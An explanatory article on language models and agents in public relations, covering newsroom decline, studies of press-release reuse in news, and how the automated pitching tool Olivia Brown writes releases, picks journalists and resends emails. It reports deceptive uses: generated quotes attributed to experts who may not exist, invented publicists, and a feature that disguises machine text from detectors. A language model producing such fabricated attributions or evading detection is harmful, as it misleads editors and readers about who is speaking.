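# Language models as automated media-relations agents and the covert manipulation of earned media

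## Earned media, small newsrooms and what counts as covert

Media relations is the part of public relations that deals with journalists. Publicists try to get a company, product, candidate or cause into the news without buying advertising. They write announcements, suggest stories to reporters, offer people for interview and draft opinion articles for clients to sign. Most of this is writing and correspondence, and software built on language models can now do much of it, including finding an angle, writing the announcement, choosing the journalists, sending the emails and following up when nobody answers. Many publicists use these tools openly, but others have used them to place articles under the names of people who do not exist, or to hide who wanted a story published.

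### Earned, paid and owned media

Publicists classify media by who controls the space. Owned media are the channels an organisation runs, such as its website, newsletter and social media accounts. Paid media is space or airtime it buys, including the labelled sponsored articles that many news sites carry. Earned media is news coverage that an outlet chooses to publish without payment from the subject. *Public Relations Specialists*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of the occupation, makes the same distinction between publicists, who get their stories covered, and advertisers, who buy the space.

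The standard tool is the press release, an announcement that an organisation sends to journalists in the hope that they will use it. It is usually written like a finished news story, with a headline, the main facts in the first paragraph and a quote from an executive, so that an editor can print it with few changes. The organisation can email it directly or pay a newswire, such as PR Newswire or Business Wire, to distribute it to many newsrooms and websites at once. (Journalists also use the word "wire" for news agencies like Reuters and the Associated Press, but those employ reporters.) Some websites republish newswire copy automatically, so a release can look a lot like news coverage even though no editor chose it.

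A pitch is a message to a journalist or editor proposing a story, an interview or an article. On a source-request service, journalists post what they need, such as a dermatologist to comment on sunscreen by four o'clock, and publicists or experts reply. An op-ed is an opinion article by someone who is not on the outlet's staff, and it carries that person's name, or byline. Editors often accept an op-ed as much for who wrote it as for its argument.

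Companies seek news coverage as well as advertising because they hope it will be more credible. Readers know that advertisers choose their own words, and they discount advertisements accordingly. A news story has passed through someone who has no stake in the company and could have ignored it. The company gives up control in return, since the reporter may call a competitor or mention the product only near the end. The story's credibility depends on the editor having made a real choice. Someone who secretly pays for a story, or misleads the editor about where it came from, gets the benefit of an independent judgement that was never properly made.

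### The information subsidy

In 1982 the communication scholar Oscar Gandy introduced the term "information subsidy" for free, ready-to-use material that lowers a newsroom's cost of producing a story. Newsrooms use more of this material because it makes news cheaper to produce, so an organisation can gain coverage by doing some of the work itself, without bribing or even persuading a reporter. Newsrooms still bear the full cost of stories that no organisation has an interest in supplying.

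The Southern Illinoisan is a regional paper in Marion, Illinois. It has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, according to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), an article from the Medill Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's journalism school. Two more people cover sport. The paper publishes online every day and in print three times a week.

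If a hospital group announces a new clinic in the area covered by a paper that size, a journalist reporting it properly might call the hospital, a patient and the county health department, and perhaps visit the site. That could take half a working day. Three reporters have thirty half-days a week between them, and they also have to cover the councils, the courts, the schools and an election. The hospital's press release provides the facts, a quote and a photograph, and an editor can have it ready in fifteen minutes. Everything in it may be true, but it may leave out that the clinic replaces a bigger one closing nearby, and the person who would have pointed that out has no publicist to send the paper a release.

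Specialist reporters face the same pressure. Vogler and Schäfer (2020), in *Growing Influence of University PR on Science News Coverage?*, cite earlier research in which almost a quarter of science journalists said they lacked the time to check their facts adequately. One specialist reporter in that literature called institutional releases "low-hanging fruit". The result is usually called churnalism, news recycled from press releases or agency copy with little checking or original reporting. Estimates of how much news begins this way vary widely. Vogler and Schäfer also acknowledge that university publicists can be competent guides to difficult material and can help scientists communicate with the public. They add that the organisations with the most influence on coverage are probably those with the resources to produce strong material.

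### Fewer reporters, more publicists

Newsrooms in the Southern Illinoisan's position, or a worse one, are hard to count, but local news is clearly shrinking. The Medill Local News Initiative counted 170 newspaper closures in the United States between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. About 5,400 papers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. Most are weeklies, and fewer than 900 publish three or more times a week. The number of counties with no professional, locally based news source rose by 26 in a year to 238, the largest annual increase in at least five years.

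*Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026) also counts 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026, but most are in the wrong places to fill the gaps. Fortune (2025), reporting on the previous year's Medill study, noted that the vast majority of new digital sites were in urban or suburban areas and that many of the papers that closed had belonged to longtime independent owners who gave up.

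Staffing has fallen further than the number of titles. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, from the newsletter reportearth (2026), uses preliminary federal data to estimate that the American newspaper industry had 78,800 jobs in December 2025, down 8% in a year and 82% since 1990. That figure covers everyone on the payroll, and reporters are a small part of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* counts 49,300 people in those occupations in 2024, of whom 28%, or about 13,800, worked for newspaper publishers. That is an average of between two and three reporters for each of the 5,400 surviving papers. The estimate is crude, since it mixes years and the Bureau counts editors separately. But large dailies employ far more than three reporters, so many small papers must have one or none.

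Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* measures local reporting through what journalists publish. The organisation, a nonprofit coalition that campaigns for local news, worked with Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists and keeps a large database of journalists. After adjusting for part-time work and for people who write for several outlets, they found 7.8 full-time-equivalent local journalists per 100,000 residents, down from roughly 40 in 2002. In 77% of counties, they found no education story in the first quarter of 2026 that mentioned a local community by name. The exact figures deserve some caution because the partners changed their method this year and used AI to help sort articles by topic, but the direction agrees with the other counts.

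Public relations, by contrast, has grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of public relations specialists at 314,500 in 2025, more than six for every journalist in its 2024 count. Everything-PR (2026), a trade site, compared same-year figures and found a ratio of 6.4 to one in 2024, double the 3.2 to one it found for 2004. BuzzStream's *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026) gives a ratio of 7.2 to one for 2025, but this probably overstates the imbalance because it comes from a federal survey of employers that excludes the self-employed, who make up about one in six journalists.

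Other ways of counting give a much smaller ratio. BuzzStream, which also sells software to publicists, elsewhere gives 1.8 publicists per journalist for the United States in 2024 and 1.6 for Britain. If editors count as journalists, Britain had more journalists than publicists in 2025, with 94,000 journalists and editors and 78,800 people in public relations. Many publicists spend their days writing speeches or running social media accounts rather than emailing reporters, and schools and universities employ more publicists than public relations and advertising firms do. "Six to one" is a fair summary of the official American figures, but it does not mean that six people are pitching each reporter.

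Pay is another hint about where writing talent goes. In May 2024, the median annual wage was $69,780 for public relations specialists and $60,280 for journalists, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For journalists at newspaper publishers, it was $46,640.

### Language models and agents

These ratios are based on headcounts, but software lets the same number of publicists send more messages. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. It can write a conventional press release about a new clinic in seconds, including a plausible but invented quote from the chief executive. Whether the details are true depends on what the user supplied and whether anyone checks them.

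An agent is a language model connected to other software and run in a loop. The user gives it a goal. The agent takes a step, such as searching a database of journalists, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it reaches the goal or a person stops it. A media-relations agent carries out several steps of pitching with little human work. Press releases have always cost newsrooms little, and an agent also lets the sender tailor one to each of several hundred newsrooms for very little money.

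### What an editor or reader may not know

None of this is covert in itself. A publicist who has a model draft a release, checks it and sends it from their own address with the client's name at the top has hidden nothing an editor needs to judge it. Covert placement means getting material published while hiding who is behind it, who paid for it, or that the named person does not exist or did not write it. A placement can hide one of these facts and be honest about the rest.

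The interest behind a text can be hidden from readers. For example, a gas supplier's agency might suggest that a retired engineer write to a local paper opposing a wind farm, and then draft most of the article. The engineer is real, believes every word and received no money. Readers would still want to know about the gas supplier, because its involvement explains why this opinion, among the many that retired engineers hold, appeared in the paper that week. Sometimes the editor knows about the supplier and doesn't tell readers.

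A payment can stay hidden even when it is obvious who benefits. Suppose a software company pays a freelance writer to praise its product in an article that the outlet has commissioned as independent journalism. Anyone can see that the company benefits from the praise, but the editor and readers cannot tell that it is an advertisement. Legal duties to disclose such arrangements vary by country and by the kind of message.

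An invented person is a different sort of deception. A lifestyle article might quote a psychologist on burnout who does not exist. The advice may be sensible, but the reporter included it because of training and experience that nobody has, and if it turns out to be harmful, there is no one to answer for it. Hoaxers could always make up an expert, but a language model now takes over most of the work of writing each answer in character and keeping the life story consistent.

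That leaves machine authorship, where an editor or reader supposes that a person wrote a text that a model wrote. Whether this is deceptive on its own is disputed, because ghostwriting is old and accepted in public relations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists drafting speeches among the duties of the job. Publicists routinely write a chief executive's quote for a press release and then ask the executive to approve it, and editors know this. On the view that machine authorship isn't deceptive, a model is just a cheaper ghostwriter, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the words, because readers rely on the named person having read them, agreed with them and accepted responsibility for them.

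There are two decent replies. The first is that a human ghostwriter talks to the client and may notice that a claim is wrong, whereas a model can supply a statistic or an anecdote that nobody involved has verified. This is a serious practical worry, but a signatory can address it by checking the draft line by line. The second reply is harder to answer. Some articles, such as a first-person essay or a dispatch from a place the writer says they visited, offer the reader the writer's own experience or reasoning. If a model made up the experience, the named person's approval does not make it true.

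An outlet's own rules can sometimes settle whether an AI-written article is deceptive. If the outlet asks contributors whether they used AI, a contributor who did and says no has lied to the editor, whatever one thinks of ghostwriting. If nobody asked, and a real person with a declared interest has checked the text and stands behind it, the case for calling the placement deceptive is weak. Proof that a machine wrote an article therefore does not by itself show that anyone deceived the editor. Showing that also requires finding out who sent the article, who paid for it and whether its author exists.

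## How much news comes from public relations

Researchers have tried for decades to measure how much news starts with publicists, and their estimates vary widely. Reviews of the older research, summarised by Vogler and Schäfer, give figures from 25% to 80% of media content. Recent studies that use software to compare press releases with articles usually find much less, and one found almost nothing. Much of the gap arises because researchers counted different things. The software also detects copied text well but rewritten text poorly, which matters more now that a language model can rewrite a release in seconds.

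### The Cardiff study

The most thorough hand count comes from Cardiff University's journalism school. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, examines two weeks of domestic news from March and April 2006. The sample includes all 2,207 domestic stories in the Guardian, the Independent, the Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, plus 402 items from the BBC and ITV evening news and two Radio 4 programmes, Today and The World at One. The team chose these outlets because it expected them to have the least recycled material.

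For each story, the researchers looked for press releases, news agency copy and earlier reports on the same subject, then judged how much of the story came from them. This took a long time because papers seldom credited such material. Only 1% of the newspaper stories credited the Press Association, Britain's main domestic news agency, or another agency. Yet about half consisted wholly or mainly of agency copy or material from other media, often under a staff reporter's name.

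The researchers traced 19% of newspaper stories and 17% of broadcast items wholly or mainly to public relations material. A Times story about a George Cross for an Iraq veteran repeated a Ministry of Defence release almost word for word. A Daily Mail article on a hay fever vaccine added nothing to a release from the drug company Cytos. Another 22% of newspaper stories mixed public relations material with other information, and the researchers suspected a release was behind a further 13% but could not find one. Health news relied on publicists most, with 37% of stories coming wholly or mainly from their material. Businesses supplied 38% of the public relations material that reached the papers, and charities and pressure groups supplied 11%.

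The study also found that 60% of newspaper stories and 34% of broadcast items came wholly or mainly from public relations, news agencies and other media combined. The 60% shows how little the papers reported for themselves, but only part of it is publicity, because it also includes other organisations' journalism, such as a news agency's court report.

Public relations material and agency copy overlap. The Cardiff researchers found 259 press and broadcast stories that seemed to come entirely from public relations, and 47% of those closely followed agency copy. In such cases, an agency journalist had probably rewritten the release before newsrooms used the agency's version. Many journalists treat agency copy as authoritative, but Press Association reporters told the researchers that they wrote up to ten stories a day.

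Lewis and colleagues also looked for signs that reporters had checked what their sources told them. They found that 87% of stories relied on a single main source. Of the newspaper stories in that group, half gave no other substantial information or opinion to put the source in context, 31% did so briefly and 19% did so thoroughly. Of the broadcast stories, 42% did so thoroughly. In a smaller group of 112 newspaper articles that depended on specific factual claims, 70% offered no corroboration. These figures count only the checks that a reader can see, so a reporter who confirmed a claim with a second person but left the call out of the story would count as not having checked.

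One story from the sample shows how a second source can change coverage. Easymoney, an online finance company, commissioned research claiming that young people were becoming more impatient, and used it to publicise its new mortgages. Newspapers reproduced the release fairly uncritically. The Today programme put the company's owner on air with a psychologist, who criticised both the findings and the practice of commissioning hasty research for publicity.

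The researchers acknowledge that the 19% is probably too low for these outlets, because they counted only what they could trace. The publicist Mark Borkowski told them that his firm had promoted the television presenter Noel Edmonds by placing a few interviews and passing selected remarks to journalists it knew, which left no press release for the researchers to find.

### Measuring copied text

Tracing 2,600 stories by hand is expensive, and deciding whether a story comes "mainly" from a release takes judgement. Later researchers have mostly given the comparison to software. One common method splits each text into every possible run of *n* consecutive words, called *n*-grams. A text of *N* words contains *N* − *n* + 1 of them. The software then checks how many of the release's runs also occur in the article:

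share of the release reused = runs of the release that also occur in the article ÷ all runs in the release

The length of the run matters because two people writing separately often use the same three words in a row but seldom the same seven. *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale* (Nicholls, 2019) tests runs of five and seven words and recommends seven. Five-word runs catch more copying that has been lightly edited, but they also catch more stock phrases. Seven-word runs can still catch some stock phrases, such as "in the early hours of the morning".

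Suppose a hospital's release includes this sentence:

> The new clinic will open in March and will treat up to 200 patients a day, the hospital said.

The sentence has 19 words, so it contains 15 five-word runs, starting with "the new clinic will open" and "new clinic will open in". It contains 13 seven-word runs. If a newspaper prints the sentence unchanged, all of them match and both scores are 100%. Now suppose an editor tidies it slightly:

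> The new clinic will open in March and treat up to 200 patients a day, according to the hospital.

The editor has removed one "will" and changed the attribution. Two long stretches survive, the first eight words and the seven from "treat" to "day". The first stretch contains four five-word runs and the second contains three, so 7 of the 15 match, or 47%. With seven-word runs, the stretches contain two and one, so only 3 of the 13 match, or 23%. A language model asked to put the sentence into fresh words might produce this:

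> The hospital's new clinic opens in March, with room for as many as 200 patients daily.

Both scores are now zero, and even a test using three-word runs would find no matches. All the information still came from the release, and nobody at the paper did any reporting. The rewrite also dropped "the hospital said", so the hospital's forecast now reads as if the paper had established it.

Journalists were rewording other people's text long before language models. Nicholls examined stories that clearly derived from other publishers and found such extensive rewriting that the remaining overlap was hard to tell from coincidence. Measuring reuse by overlapping text therefore already undercounted it, and the undercount should get worse as language models make rewriting easier. Direct quotes are the part of a press release most likely to survive, because rewording one misquotes the speaker. Even so,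 Nicholls found that the Mirror and the Telegraph printed slightly different versions of a politician's refusal to take part in television debates.

Other software compares meaning. *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?* (Spangher, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a model that estimates whether sentences in an article support or contradict sentences in a release. A method like this could match the reworded clinic sentence to the original. The researchers collected about 650,000 articles that linked to 250,000 releases. They report that most articles discussing a release simply repeated it. Articles in the quarter that most contradicted their releases used a median of nine sources, compared with three in the quarter that least contradicted them. Because every article in the collection linked to a release, the study cannot show what proportion of all news starts with one. It is evidence about how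 journalists handle releases they have decided to cover, and many of the releases in the collection came from large companies.

Journalists also put more work into some releases than others. *Reconsidering churnalism* (2020) found that they were more likely to build their own story from a corporate release when it had certain qualities that make events newsworthy. They turned other releases they selected into stories with little extra work. A routine announcement that gets into the paper may therefore receive less scrutiny than a dramatic one.

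### Lower counts from the Netherlands, Britain and America

Boumans (2018) traced 4,455 press releases from companies and non-governmental organisations into Dutch newspapers and news agency copy over ten years in *Subsidizing the news?*. The study distinguished articles that a release had prompted from articles that reproduced its wording. About one newspaper article in ten began with a release, and the agency's share was slightly higher. According to Nicholls's description of the study, the one-in-ten figure covers only articles that mentioned the sampled organisations. Boumans found no routine copying and pasting at the newspapers or the agency, and no growth in reliance on releases over the decade.

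Nicholls found much less text from press releases in the news. He collected everything that a group of leading American and British news sites published in one month of 2017, about 162,000 articles, and compared it with 125,508 news agency articles and about 24,600 releases from PR Newswire. The releases contained 13.2 million different seven-word sequences, of which only 33,000, or 0.25%, appeared on the news sites. Text from the releases made up 0.05% of what the sites published, while agency text made up 27.3%. The sites usually credited agency text when they used a lot of it.

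Nicholls considers the agency figure robust but is much more cautious about the figure for releases. The release figure shows that large national newsrooms rarely reused the wording of releases companies sent through PR Newswire. The newsrooms could still have taken ideas and facts from those releases, or used material that reached them another way.

### Why the studies disagree

The share of news attributed to public relations can make publicists look powerful or powerless, depending on the denominator. Vogler and Schäfer compared 5,378 releases and news items from the University of Zurich with articles in four Swiss newspapers between 2003 and 2017. They classed 2,296 articles as based on a release, which is 16% of the 13,985 articles that mentioned the university but 0.13% of the 1.75 million articles the papers published.

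The main studies each report a share of something different:

| Study | What the percentage describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Domestic newspaper stories wholly or mainly from public relations | 19% |
| Boumans | Newspaper articles mentioning the sampled organisations that began with a release | About 10% |
| Vogler and Schäfer | Articles mentioning one university that matched a release | 16% |
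| Nicholls | Seven-word runs in PR Newswire releases that appeared on news sites | 0.25% |
| Nicholls | News content that matched PR Newswire releases | 0.05% |

Cardiff's researchers counted stories, so a three-sentence item in a news-in-brief column counted as much as a full page. Such items made up a quarter of their newspaper sample and were particularly likely to come from publicists. Nicholls counted words, so short items count for very little in his results. An article that takes its subject, facts and only interviewee from a release but shares few phrases with it might count fully in the Cardiff study and add almost nothing to Nicholls's total.

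The researchers also looked for releases in different places. The Cardiff team searched for anything that might have been the source of each story. Boumans collected releases from organisations' websites and staff, and Nicholls suggests that this could explain the gap between the two results better than any difference in method. PR Newswire carries only some of the releases that companies write, and none of their private emails. Nicholls quotes the head of a small agency, from earlier interview research, saying "we never, ever, send press releases out any more". The agency emailed its news copy to journalists instead. Researchers can compare an article with a public archive, but they usually have no access to a reporter's inbox. Pitching software that writes a separate email to each reporter would increase the amount of material that researchers can't see.

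News agencies complicate the count further. Of the 33,000 runs of text that Nicholls traced from PR Newswire to the news sites, 14,000 had also appeared in agency copy, so some of that text may have reached the sites through an agency. *The agency makes the (online) news world go round*, by Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, traced a year of output from a Dutch news agency and found that up to 75% of online news articles came from the agency, often with little or no editing. If the agency takes a story from a publicist, many outlets may publish it without seeing the press release. A study that traces articles only as far as the agency will classify all of them as agency journalism.

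News agencies also reword each other's material. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compared English-language articles from the Slovenian agency STA with articles from 15 foreign agencies and found related content in 52% of the STA articles. Sentence-for-sentence reuse was uncommon, and writers more often merged or rearranged several sentences. By the end of such a chain, two or three people would already have rewritten the text of a press release.

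These studies don't settle whether newsrooms are becoming more dependent on releases. Vogler and Schäfer report increasing influence for the University of Zurich, but the correlation with time was weak (0.24, p = 0.39), so a trend of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The average number of articles per release fell. Boumans found that reliance was stable over ten years. Both studies end before language models became common, and neither had access to private email. Of the Cardiff findings, the one on workload seems least dependent on method. The national papers' editorial content nearly tripled between 1985 and 2006, from about 15 broadsheet pages a day to 41, while the number of editorial staff stayed roughly level.

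### Most releases get nowhere

Publicists can supply a noticeable part of the news even if editors discard most of their releases. Binderkrantz, Jensen and colleagues searched five newspapers for coverage of all 356 press releases that five major Danish interest groups issued in a year (*No, issuing a press release is not a good way*). For 84% of the releases, they found no story that referred explicitly to the release. They found more connections when they included stories on the same topic, although many releases still had none. Keyword searches found relevant articles more efficiently than tests of shared wording.

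Releases that receive coverage also tend to receive it from only one outlet. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a collection of releases and news articles built to train AI models. Of the 32,789 releases covered by the 17 outlets it tracked, 28,735, or 88%, were covered by only one. The builders removed pairs in which the article and release were nearly identical, so the collection is a poor guide to copying, and the share of its releases that received coverage does not apply to releases in general.

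Cheap automated pitching makes a low success rate less of a deterrent, although editors may respond by ignoring more releases.

### What journalists report

Surveys give much higher numbers. Cision's *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026) reports that 66% of 1,899 journalists across 19 markets relied on press releases, pitches and similar material for story ideas. In Muck Rack's 2026 survey, 86% of journalists said at least some of their work had begun with a pitch, according to the University of Minnesota's *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack's The State of Journalism 2026*.

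Both companies sell software to publicists, and Cision also owns PR Newswire, so they have an interest in showing that journalists depend on publicists. The percentages may still be accurate, because the surveys count even journalists who rarely use publicists' material. A reporter who wrote 200 articles in a year and got the idea for one from a pitch would count toward Muck Rack's 86%. If every reporter in a newsroom took one article in ten from publicists, the survey figure would be 100%, although only 10% of the articles came from publicists.

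The same surveys suggest that journalists find most pitches irrelevant. In Cision's survey, 72% said that fewer than a quarter of the pitches they received were relevant, and 43% of Muck Rack's respondents said relevant pitches were rare. Both companies sell tools for choosing which journalists to contact, so these answers also suit their commercial interests. Cision found that 53% opposed AI-generated pitches, citing concerns about accuracy and personalisation.

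Self-reports are weak evidence of how much news comes from public relations. Vogler and Schäfer cite earlier work in which publicists said they successfully influenced the news, while journalists said they rarely relied on publicists' material. Both groups had professional reasons to answer as they did.

Cision's announcement illustrates the counting problem. It appears in full on the website of Australian Associated Press, a national news agency, above a disclaimer that the agency had no part in creating it. Software comparing the two texts would find a perfect match on a news organisation's site, although no journalist chose or wrote it.

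### Local papers and machine rewriting

The Cardiff team studied national outlets with large staffs. The share could be well above 19% at a paper with two or three reporters. What a paper covers also affects which publicists can get stories into it. In Vogler and Schäfer's study, the Swiss tabloid Blick based a smaller share of its articles on university releases than the quality daily Neue Zürcher Zeitung did. The researchers suggest that this was partly because tabloids never had science pages to fill.

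Local coverage can also lead to national coverage. During the Cardiff study, a group called Friends of Norfolk Dialect sent a typed release to 13 regional outlets. Local radio and news agencies picked it up, and then the Times and the Guardian ran stories, although the group had not contacted any national newsdesk. The group was an exception, since ordinary citizens accounted for only 2% of the public relations material in the national papers.

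*Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence of machine rewriting at small outlets. The researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and found people at two outlets using the models to write news. One outlet was in southern California and the other covered a small Mediterranean country. The researchers matched the conversations to 111 published articles.

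The users gave the models 182 pieces of source material, 34 of them press releases. This is a minimum, because the researchers counted a release only when they found the same text online. In 19 of the 123 requests for an article, users supplied only press releases. For the median article, about 62% of the model's draft reappeared in the same order in the published version, which suggests limited editing. Most of the articles came out the same day or the next.

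Two outlets are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers found them only because their staff had used a chatbot that made its conversations public. Without those records, a reader could have seen a local article under a local name and had no reason to suspect that a language model had produced it from a press release. The practice has probably spread, since researchers using a machine-text detector classed about 9% of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as at least partly AI-written, with higher rates at small local papers (Tobitt, 2025, *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*). That figure does not measure how many of the articles began as press releases.

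In Britain, large publishers are centralising news production. In *The hollowing out of local newspapers*, Bisiani, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) followed 27 local papers owned by Reach, the country's largest publisher, using monthly samples from 2019, 2022 and 2025. The share of original content fell from 79.7% to 56.5%, according to King's College London's *Newspapers at risk of becoming 'zombie' titles as local content disappears* (2026). The decline accelerated after Reach set up a national content hub in 2024 and introduced Guten, an AI-assisted tool that rewrites stories for use across its titles.

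The study measured originality and local relevance, but not how much of the shared material came from publicists. Journalists at other Reach titles may have reported it themselves. But national and lifestyle pieces, such as a consumer survey or an expert's advice on sleep, were more than seven times as likely as local news to appear in several papers. A publicist who gets such a story accepted once could see it in many local papers, in slightly different words each time.

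## How an automated pitching system works

Software can easily produce the household tips and consumer warnings that spread so readily between local papers. Olivia Brown, a British tool launched in July 2025, generates ideas for such stories, writes the press releases, finds journalists and emails them. It costs £250 a month. Waugh's *Automated PR tool is bombarding UK media with AI-generated content* (2025), an article in the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, is the fullest account of the tool.

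Olivia Brown's maker, Fery Kaszoni, also founded Search Intelligence, a digital PR agency. Clients of such agencies mainly want links. Search engines treat a link from an established news site as evidence that a page deserves a high ranking, so a boiler company can gain from a link in a national paper even if nobody who reads the article buys a boiler. The article doesn't have to be about the company, and can just include a paragraph of heating advice from one of its engineers.

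As Waugh describes it, Olivia Brown starts with the kind of story outlets already publish and generates more like it, whereas publicists traditionally start with a story and look for outlets that might want it.

Kaszoni has suggested that the tool became a £250,000-a-year business within months. Waugh took this to mean that hundreds of agencies or publicists were already using it. At the advertised price a subscription costs £3,000 a year, so £250,000 would come from about 83 subscriptions, though there may still be hundreds of users if colleagues share accounts.

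### Finding the story

The user enters the address of a client's website. The software reads the site to work out what the client does, then suggests 100 headlines. The user can rule out subjects, such as the royal family.

Journalists at the Sun and other papers showed Waugh inboxes that received dozens of poor releases a day from firms with links to Search Intelligence. The headlines included "Roof expert: 4 home red flags costing £30k" and "The UK's most DANGEROUS areas for pedestrians REVEALED". Kaszoni did not answer when Waugh asked whether Olivia Brown was behind the surge.

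A roofing company's website shows what the company sells and is unlikely to contain evidence that four common faults cost £30,000 to repair, so somebody has to look for that evidence after the software has written the headline. A publicist who can't find it must either drop the story or stretch the facts. The pedestrian story needs casualty figures for every area in the country. Kaszoni says Olivia Brown does not analyse data and users have to supply their own.

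Large companies sell similar features. In 2025, PR Newswire announced a tool that suggests story angles from trending topics and turns a single press release into videos, blog posts and personalised pitches.

### Writing the release

The user picks a headline, and the software returns a finished release with quotes. Kaszoni says users can add quotes from their own experts, but screenshots that Press Gazette saw suggest the tool will also generate quotes. If nobody approves a generated quote, the release contains a statement no one has made, attributed to an expert who may not exist.

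The tool also includes software to "camouflage" its text from machine-text detectors. Publicists who are open about using AI have little need for that.

Soon after Waugh's article, Kaszoni replied that the platform tells users throughout to quote genuine experts and to revise, edit and fact-check every story before sending it. He added that practically every PR tool can now write releases and that Olivia Brown just joins the steps. The second point is largely fair, since Axios' *The public relations field grapples with AI* (2023) had already described one product that drafted releases and pitches and another that selected journalists to receive them.

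The first point depends on how users spend the time they save. Kaszoni advertised that the tool could cut the time a campaign takes by up to 95%. With a 95% cut, an eight-hour campaign would take 24 minutes, which leaves little time to reach an expert, get a real quote and check the facts. He says the saved time is meant for that work, but a user who spends it that way no longer saves 95%.

Machine-written text had become common in press releases well before Olivia Brown. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated its share in 537,413 corporate releases. They compared word frequencies in human and machine writing and found the mixture of the two that best explained the releases as a whole, rather than classifying each one. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human-written sentences and 5% of model-written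 ones. If it occurs in 2% of all sentences in a set of releases, a model probably wrote a quarter of the sentences in that set, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The actual estimate combines many words.

On the distribution service Newswire, the share of releases attributed to language models reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. On PR Newswire, which tends to serve larger companies, it levelled off at about 16%. Among releases from United Nations country teams, it rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. The method also attributed 2–3% of corporate releases to models before ChatGPT existed, so a small part of each figure is error.

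Liang and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have levelled off because most people willing to use the tools had already started, or because newer models' writing had become harder to distinguish from a person's. Their data stop in September 2024, so they probably understate current use. The estimates show that AI assistance is ordinary in press releases, but they also include text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised.

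### Choosing the journalists

The next step takes the release and returns a list of people to send it to. Olivia Brown looks for journalists who have covered similar stories. Parekh and Patel (2023) built an early system for the same job and explained how it works in *PressMatch*.

They began with about 267,000 news articles and kept only journalists who had written at least ten. Their program removes common words such as "the" and reduces the rest to their root forms. It then gives each word a weight:

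weight = times the word appears in the text × log(all articles ÷ articles that contain the word)

A word in every article gets a weight of zero, since log(1) is zero, and a rare word counts for a lot. The weights turn each text into a list of numbers, or vector. The program compares two vectors by the angle between them, using the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (sum of the products of matching weights ÷ product of the two vectors' lengths)

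The distance ranges from 0, for two texts that use the same words in the same proportions, to 1, for two with no weighted words in common. It depends only on the angle between the texts' vectors, so a short release can match a long article.

Suppose a hospital has a release about its new clinic, and the archive holds 1,000 articles. One is a health reporter's piece about waiting times, and another is a property reporter's piece about a developer turning an old hospital into flats. With logarithms to base 10, and only four words to keep things simple, the weights might be:

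| Word | Articles containing it | Weight in the release | Weight in the health article | Weight in the property article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hospital | 100 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| clinic | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| flats | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The distance from the release is 0.11 to the health article and 0.89 to the property article. PressMatch finds the five closest articles in its archive and suggests the people who wrote them, so it would probably suggest the health reporter.

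Journalists who write about a subject may not want a press release about it. A reporter who has spent months investigating safety failures at the hospital's clinics would rank near the top because her articles use the same words as the release. So would a reporter who covered the new clinic yesterday and has no reason to do so again. Parekh and Patel did not test whether the journalists their program suggested went on to run the stories. They did test a companion program that sorts articles into subject categories, and its output matched at least one of the writer's listed beats for 58% of articles.

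Finding the right email address was harder. The researchers guessed each journalist's address from the person's name and outlet, then searched a list of about 2.6 million addresses for similar ones. Of the 554 matches, only 79 (14%) were correct. They classed 127 as false and 348 as invalid. They could not fix the problem by requiring a closer match, because the correct matches had an average similarity score of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the false ones.

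Publicists can now buy much better contact lists, so the 14% figure is weak evidence about current products. But Olivia Brown made the same kind of mistake. Alex Cassidy, who runs the content marketing agency NeoMam Studios, told Waugh that the tool's list came from public web pages and sometimes included people who shared a journalist's name. It had confused a researcher in New Zealand with a reporter at the Press Association. Cassidy's agency is in the same market as Kaszoni's, but his example is specific enough to be credible.

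### Sending and following up

The tool sends the release to hundreds of journalists at once. A feature called "Relentless Follow-up" then emails those who have not replied. Kaszoni advises users to write a great subject line "and keep on re-sending". If a release goes to 300 journalists and almost none reply, sending each of them two reminders brings the total to nearly 900 emails.

One reminder can help a journalist who missed the first email. But the software can't distinguish journalists who missed it from those who read the release and didn't want it. The second group is much larger, so it receives most of the reminders.

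Some senders avoid being held accountable for their pitches. Waugh (2025) found in *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content* that three linked British agencies constantly changed their email addresses so that journalists could not block them, and often ignored questions about their own releases. Another British firm admitted pitching under the names of publicists it had invented, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026).

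Little research has tested whether journalists reply more often when a model rewrites the pitch for each recipient. The closest experiments tested charity appeals. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that messages written for the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one study and did no better in the other. Messages written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. Journalists choosing a story may respond differently from donors. If the same pattern holds for them, tailoring will help only when the matching is good, and an email complimenting the New Zealand researcher on his recent reporting would do worse than a plain release.

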